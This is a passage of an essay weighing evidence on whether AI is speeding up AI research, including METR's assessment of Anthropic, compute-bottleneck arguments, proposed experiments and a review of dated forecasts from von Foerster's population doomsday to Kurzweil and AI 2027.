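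The final grades may have been a poor measure in any case. The second half of the original run, which had the same starting agent and human-built rewriter as the comparison runs, ended at 0.778. All three results were close to 0.78, which may mean that rewriting the harness had little more to offer for these tasks and this model. If so, competent rewriters would all reach about the same grade and could differ only in speed. More runs would show whether the difference in speed was real, but Srikanth and colleagues say the cost would be prohibitive, because each run would mean repeating the whole process and testing the resulting agent.

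### What the companies count

AI companies improve their systems on a far larger scale than Weco, but not in controlled experiments, and they choose which figures to publish. Chan and colleagues note Anthropic's report that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.

In September Anthropic published a more demanding measure, based on ratings of its own research categories. It found that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, meaning it did the work itself under high-level human supervision. Anthropic put the February share at under 1 per cent, while Chan and colleagues date the rise from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude helped to assess its own work.

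Even if the ratings are right, the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose that 26 per cent now takes people no time and the rest takes as long as before. The whole would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain has to come from AI helping people with the other three-quarters.

In September, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Agents that need this much help may save researchers a lot of time or hardly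 any, depending on how long researchers take to notice and fix problems. OpenAI is now working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Why more code need not mean faster research

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies to code as well. If writing code took up half of each project and AI made it instant, a researcher who still had to choose, run and interpret the experiments could finish at most twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about Anthropic, noting that under such a strict bottleneck total code output is limited too. A company whose output rises far beyond that limit must be writing code it would not have bothered with before, such as extra variations on an experiment. That code may be useful, but each line probably adds less. Kwa presents the model as his own opinion and says some of his colleagues disagree.

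The discussion of his post includes the example of a team that can now test more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

People also overestimate how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked on real tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, though the programmers believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) reported in February on a later trial with newer tools. Programmers from the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both margins of error included no effect. Some programmers and tasks had dropped out, and METR thinks those may be the ones that gain most from AI, so the trial probably understates the gain by an unknown amount.

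METR (2026) surveyed people on how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was three times, while the median answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These are opinions, but they suggest that people distinguish working faster from achieving more.

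### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives outsiders their closest look so far at whether AI is speeding up a leading company's research. From mid-August to late October, a small team studied internal test scores, records of computing power, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

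METR's main measure was an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic keeps for its own models, modelled on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the report's conclusions at length.

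According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the estimate depends partly on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and has not released. Zvi notes that an earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how much the answer changes with the method of analysis.

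Anthropic's own estimates had been rising too. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below double and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher than double.

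| Estimate | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private risk report, August | Just below 2 | Brinsa |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in that report | 1.97 | Brinsa |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | Zvi |
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
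| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |

All of these figures are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. But Chan and Huamani report two of METR's own warnings in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The speed-up may not extend from tasks with clear answers to messier work that is hard to score, and Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

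Anthropic had committed in advance to a threshold in its safety policy. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it is progressing, or expects to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate it reached before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The policy then calls for stronger protection against theft of Anthropic's models and closer monitoring of its own development work. Altman and Musk gave no criterion of this kind when they announced the singularity.

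The rule still left room for disagreement. Anthropic judged in August that its models had not crossed the line, and in November it told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed it, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't show whether the company is above or below 2. A better rule would specify how certain the estimate has to be.

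### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR mostly used elimination to find the cause of the acceleration. The team was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training runs faster than before. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, a large new supply of data or one research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but it has gone on too long for any of them to explain it now. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026 and for less of it in late 2025. On the October estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

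Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. METR had warned in May that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions, and its trial with programmers supports this warning. Even accurate answers would not imply that research was progressing 12 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

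Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this point with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Twelve times as much labour with the same chips would make progress only about 3.9 times as fast. To double the pace, a company would need either about 3.5 times as much labour or twice as much of both labour and research computing.

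Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to expand its research computing, since faster researchers can use more chips. METR excluded faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but research computing powers the experiments that come before a training run. Once Tadepalli allows for extra research computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In a rough calculation where labour and chips grow in step, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the formula's result, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent.

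His argument has a gap because he infers the growth in research computing from Anthropic's incentives. METR saw much more of the relevant data, but outsiders can't check how the team used it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said full publication could help other companies go faster. He also agreed with many of the conclusions and promised an analysis by Anthropic itself.

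McCandlish's reason may be sincere, and METR was free to disclose how much its findings relied on the missing material. But the 80 per cent figure is an expert judgement that nobody else can reproduce. It deserves more weight than a company's claim about itself and less than a published experiment.

The dispute matters because a software intelligence explosion would take place on a fixed stock of chips. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from running more experiments on more chips, that acceleration would slow once the company stopped adding chips.

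### What the public measures show

METR's time horizons were for a long time the best-known public measure of AI progress. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January 2026, METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It also found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, less than half the roughly seven months it had reported in 2025. METR later corrected a modelling choice that had inflated the January figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

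The faster trend began in 2024, too early to be the effect of AI improving itself, since AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are a better explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which predicted later data better. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to these models. A new training method can speed up progress without AI improving itself, so a steeper curve is not enough to show that AI is improving itself.

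The time horizons can't show whether progress sped up again in late 2025. In the spring, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

Epoch's index has not reached its maximum, and it shows no doubling. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, treats this steady rise as something both sides of the debate accept.

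Several differences could explain why METR found an acceleration that Epoch's index does not show. Epoch tracks the best publicly available model from any company, whereas METR followed one company and counted its unreleased models. A company catching up with its competitors would speed up without moving the overall frontier. The writer Benjamin Todd made a similar point in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggesting that Anthropic's revenue might grow more slowly once it had caught up with OpenAI's. He thought at the time that it was too early to say whether an acceleration had begun, partly because Mythos was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large training run. METR's study has resolved his concern about training runs but has not ruled out catching up, which would explain the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when the team included other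 companies' models.

Epoch's index can help settle this. If AI research has sped up generally and companies release the resulting models, the best score should rise by nearly 30 points in the year after September 2026. If only Anthropic has sped up and was mostly catching up, the rise should be closer to 15 points.

In September, before METR published its results, Naam had argued that there was no sign of acceleration. He relied mainly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, which he said showed little improvement from one model to the next and automation of only short stretches of the work. OpenAI drew these tasks from real research, so they are a better guide than ordinary benchmarks to what slows researchers down. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But OpenAI's records don't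 cover Anthropic, and Naam drew his conclusion about the whole field before anyone outside Anthropic had seen its newest models.

Naam also suggests that companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. If each advance is harder than the last, growing help from AI is already keeping the line on Epoch's index straight when it would otherwise bend downwards. A steady trend is therefore only weak evidence that AI isn't helping.

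### Faster research that still can't sustain itself

METR's doubling and Naam's doubts are compatible if AI is speeding up research that still depends on growing amounts of money, staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises by about 9 per cent per index point, below the threshold of 15 per cent, which is consistent with this explanation.

The 15 per cent can be read to mean that each new point takes about 15 per cent more research than the one before. If each point makes research only 9 per cent more productive through AI, and nothing else grows, each point takes about 5.5 per cent longer than the last. After 16 points, roughly a year's progress at the recent pace, a new point would take more than twice as long as at the start. Progress doesn't slow down because companies keep hiring and buying chips, and with enough of both it can accelerate. Under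 these figures AI's contribution is large, but it would fade if the other inputs stopped growing.

The 9 per cent is an average, and METR's result suggests that the latest internal models may help more. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it said its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version. Even if there is no bottleneck, the loop may not have passed its threshold, because research can become steadily harder without ever reaching a hard limit.

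Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounded, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. That result depends mostly on the assumption of compounding. A single doubling could be the start of an explosion, but it fits equally well with a one-off gain, in which Anthropic's staff delegated the tasks that AI does well and progress then continued steadily at the new speed.

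### The result that would decide it

The decisive evidence would be a series of AI generations in which each improves the next at least as much as the previous one improved it, with no extra people or chips. The ignition test was a small version of this, limited to the code around one fixed model. A company could run a fuller version covering the whole process of building a model.

The company would give an AI system a fixed number of chips, a fixed human staff and, say, three months to build a better AI researcher. It would then give the successor the same resources and time, and repeat the process at least once more. The company and its critics would have to agree beforehand on a set of research tasks for measuring the gains, because otherwise each generation could specialise in whatever raises the score. The loop would be sustaining itself if the proportional gain stayed the same or grew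 from one generation to the next, and fading if the gain shrank each time, even if the first gain was large. The company would need several runs of each stage, since Weco's three were not enough.

A different experiment would measure how much of the present acceleration comes from AI. The company would randomly assign some research teams to use year-old models, give every team the same computing budget, and compare how far each group improved an algorithm. The teams with old models should fall well behind if METR is right, but if Tadepalli is right, equal budgets should remove much of the difference between Anthropic's old pace and its new one.

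Both experiments would be expensive, and a company competing with others has little reason to handicap its own teams. It could try small versions of the experiments first, though the results might not hold for the largest models. Separately from METR's study, Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who could confirm the results of such a test without publishing the methods behind them.

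## How dated predictions have turned out

Companies may never run the expensive experiments that could settle whether AI can improve itself without limit, but checking an old forecast costs little if it included a date. One of the most exact dates published for a singularity, 13 November 2026, has now passed. That forecast concerned the size of the human population, but the reasoning behind it was much like that of people who extend curves of AI progress.

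### The doomsday curve

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. People cooperate, the three argued, so a larger population copes better with its surroundings and grows faster. This assumption leads to hyperbolic growth, and the best fit to the estimates was:

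population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In von Foerster's formula, the population becomes infinite at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke. It would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, as *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, points out. The formula also gives each year's growth rate as 99 per cent divided by the number of years left. The table compares the formula's population and growth rates with rounded United Nations estimates.

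| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1985 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% | 1.0% |

For about thirty years the formula underestimated world population. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-ups in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, half-way to the predicted date. But according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come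 true* (2026), the population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993. The same article quotes the historian Alan MacEachern as saying that the formula was more accurate than most demographers for a time, including the 1970s and 1980s.

The growth rates show that the forecast had gone wrong well before then. Real growth peaked in the 1960s and was below the formula's rate by about 1980. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also dates the divergence to the late 1970s. In 1995 the formula gave almost the right population, but real growth was only half the rate the formula required. Anyone who checked only the population would therefore have thought the forecast was holding for about fifteen years after its central claim, that growth would keep accelerating, had become false. People testing for an intelligence explosion could make the same mistake if they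 measured only how capable AI systems are, and not whether each doubling takes less time than the last.

### Why two thousand years of data did not help

The formula fitted the historical estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought the extrapolation was safe because doomsday was only 4 per cent beyond their last data point. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his day, and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula required the population to grow from three billion to infinity in that last 4 per cent of the time.

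Many other dates fitted the past about as well. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, preferred 2052, give or take ten years. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), Johansen and Sornette also tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and each date fitted with a slightly different exponent. *Hominid evolution* (2010) put the date at about 2040 and, using data from before 2000, found no clear deviation from the curve. Its formula gives 6 billion people for 2000, which is nearly right, but about 17 billion for 2026, roughly twice the real figure. The 5.5-year margin in the 1960 paper measured how closely the data fixed the date if the formula was right, without allowing for the chance that it was wrong.

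The formula also left out the causes of growth. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, explains in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that the population grew mainly because more children survived, not because people had more children. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told the magazine that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

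Biology would have kept the population from following the curve anyway. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the predicted date, so by May 2025 the population would have had to double in nine months, with every woman and girl on Earth giving birth to twins. Ord calls this limit generation time.

Some forecasters did better by modelling births and deaths separately. A United Nations projection from the late 1950s put the population in 2000 at about 6.3 billion, which was 3 per cent too high, compared with 13 per cent for the formula. But Frank Notestein, the most influential demographer in the United States at the time, was much further off in 1945, when he expected only 3.3 billion.

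The subtitle of the 1960 paper forecast an infinite population only if growth continued as before, so the failure shows that the condition was false, not that the arithmetic was wrong. The authors also urged people to halve the birth rate, and the fertility rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, but it is hard to believe that one paper's warning prevented the disaster. Spears doubts that even governments' coercive policies were needed, because birth rates have been falling almost everywhere for decades.

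The curve may still have described something real. According to the Tiroler Tageszeitung, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, told the Austrian news agency APA that larger populations may produce more knowledge, which helps more people survive. Jones's model of research has a similar loop. The population loop broke when people who could afford more children chose to have fewer. AI companies are unlikely to run fewer AI researchers as those get cheaper, so an AI loop probably wouldn't break for the same reason. But the population curve shows that a feedback loop can work for centuries and then stop far short of its singularity. The economist Javier Birchenall made a similar point about AI in *Science* this autumn, writing that today's rates of progress may be real and have large consequences without leading to endless acceleration.

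### Human-level machines by a given year

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, as were some of his contemporaries who made more confident predictions. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* reports that the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Both of his forecasts were clear enough for everyone to see that they had failed.

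In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Nobody can check this, because someone could always claim that the means existed but nobody had used them properly. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. He did not say how to recognise an intelligence greater than human, and he died in 2024, so other people will have to decide what he would have counted.

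In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, the same dates he had given before. In 2002 he also accepted a bet, with $20,000 at stake, from the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who thinks no computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on written rules in advance, including a two-hour interview of each candidate by each judge. The length matters because in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute chats, a result that Kurzweil could now claim as a win if the bet had no written rules.

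Kurzweil's record also shows why forecasters shouldn't mark their own work. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, checked the forecasts for 2009 that he had made ten years earlier in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They divided them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers worked through in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments:

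| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

About 43 per cent of the assessments were at least weakly favourable. In two reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned himself, 102 of 108 predictions (94 per cent) and 127 of 147 (86 per cent) were rated correct.

Armstrong and colleagues found the volunteers' result impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They were more troubled by the gap between the two scores, since a forecaster who counts misses as hits can't learn from them. They recommended paying more attention to Kurzweil's model, in which computers improve exponentially, than to his personal judgement. In 2020 Armstrong organised a similar check of the same book's predictions for 2019, and volunteers judged more than half of them plainly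 false. Kurzweil did worse over twenty years than over ten, which is a reason to be less confident in his forecasts for 2029 and 2045.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario that describes an intelligence explosion almost month by month. In it, a fictional company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's median date for such systems, the one he thought as likely to be too early as too late, was already 2028 when "AI 2027" came out. People keep control in one of the scenario's two endings, so El Louadi goes too far in describing it, along with a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years.

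This makes the scenario harder to score than its title suggests. If 2027 ends without a superintelligence, the story will be wrong, but its authors already considered that date earlier than the most balanced guess. Their published medians and the many smaller predictions along the way are fairer tests.

AI 2027 made predictions for 2025 that its authors graded in February 2026. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that the measurable quantities had moved at only about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. If everything continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028 and superintelligence in the spring of 2029. The authors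 graded their own work, as Kurzweil had, but their grading is easier to believe because the result was unflattering.

The scenario also predicts how much AI will speed up AI research. In early 2026 the fictional company's AI systems make its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would otherwise, and in early 2027 its newer systems triple the pace. METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a rough comparison. If the pace had doubled by October and would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI, then AI was making research about 1.7 times as fast, which is between the scenario's two figures. But METR measured something slightly different, the improvement of whole models on well-specified tasks, and if Tadepalli is right about the extra computing power, the true figure is lower.

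The authors' dates have moved in both directions. In late 2025 Kokotajlo said that his median had moved to around 2030. In April 2026 he and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates for AI that can fully automate programming about a year and a half earlier, to 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland. One reason was that METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed.

### The sceptics' record

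Sceptics also make forecasts, though they less often give dates. The oldest successful one is Dreyfus's 1965 argument that AI research would stall. Armstrong and colleagues call his work very prescient, and say that computer scientists at the time had good reasons to ignore a philosopher but would have been wrong to do so. But Dreyfus had also written that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program beat him.

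More recent sceptics have often underestimated AI on particular tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best model to score about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it scored 50 per cent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. People with outstanding forecasting records put the chance at 2.3 per cent on average, and specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

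The Brier score, which can rate language models, can also rate Good and these forecasters. For a single yes-or-no event, it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. If Good meant 60 per cent by "more probable than not", his score is 0.36. The forecasters who gave the gold medal a 2.3 per cent chance score 0.95, and the specialists score 0.84. Each score rests on one prediction, which is not enough to judge Good or the forecasters.

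Several well-known people have made bolder claims:

- **Ramez Naam** told Popular Science in about 2014 that AI was not moving towards general systems at all, only towards better specialised ones. That was a fair description of the programs of the time, such as IBM's Watson, which won a television quiz but couldn't play chess. As a forecast it failed within a decade.
- **Yann LeCun** said on a podcast in January 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however large the model was. By 2023 language models were answering that question correctly.
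- **Bill Gates** told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in October 2023 that the technology behind GPT seemed to have reached a plateau, and that he did not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4. By METR's later measurements, GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. Gates had not said how he would measure the difference, so a defender could point to the disappointment with GPT-5 among users.

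Marcus's article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022) is harder to score, because it gave no date or measure for the wall. Models have since improved greatly at reasoning, one of the weaknesses he described, but they still produce confident-sounding falsehoods, which was another. His bet with Brundage is much easier to score, because it has a date and a measure. Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027.

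Enthusiasts' predictions of when machines would match people at everything have mostly been wrong, and so have sceptics' predictions of how soon machines would pass a particular test. This may be because companies can train models for a test once it exists, but nobody can train directly for "everything". This record is a reason to doubt sceptics who say that AI won't pass some named test for decades, and also enthusiasts who think that passing it would prove AI can do the rest.

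### When changing a date is honest

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so a new date isn't a fault in itself. The change is more likely to reflect learning than evasion if the forecaster said beforehand what would count as being wrong, and if the new prediction rules out something that could happen soon, as Lakatos's standard requires. The second condition also applies to sceptics, who can escape a failed forecast by changing the test instead of the date.

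In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might refuse to play out of boredom. When IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, reached the level of the world champion in the 1990s, he said he had been wrong about how much thought chess requires. He openly gave up his old claim and changed the test.

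Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. In November he announced that it had happened. He never specified a test, so he was free to postpone the date or announce success.

| Revision | Test stated beforehand? | New risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Johansen and Sornette put the population singularity at 2052 | Not for the new version, in which slower growth is already part of a move to "a new regime" | Little, unless someone defines the new regime |
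| Kokotajlo and Lifland move their dates later, then earlier | Yes, with scores and milestones for each period | Yes, since automated programming should arrive within a few years |
| Hofstadter drops chess as a sign of general intelligence | Yes, beating the best players | Little, but he gave up the old claim |
| Musk moves "smarter than any one person" from 2025 to 2026 or 2027 | No | No, because only he decides whether it has happened |

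A predicted date that always stays the same distance away is suspicious, but it can be honest. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year should always see even odds of it happening within about six and a half years, however long they have already waited. That belief can still be tested, because it gives only a 4 per cent chance of thirty years passing without the breakthrough. The AI executive who told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away made a claim that is harder to defend. If it means at least even odds within a year, the chance of being wrong five years in a row is at most about 3 per cent. Readers can notice such a run only if they keep the old forecasts.
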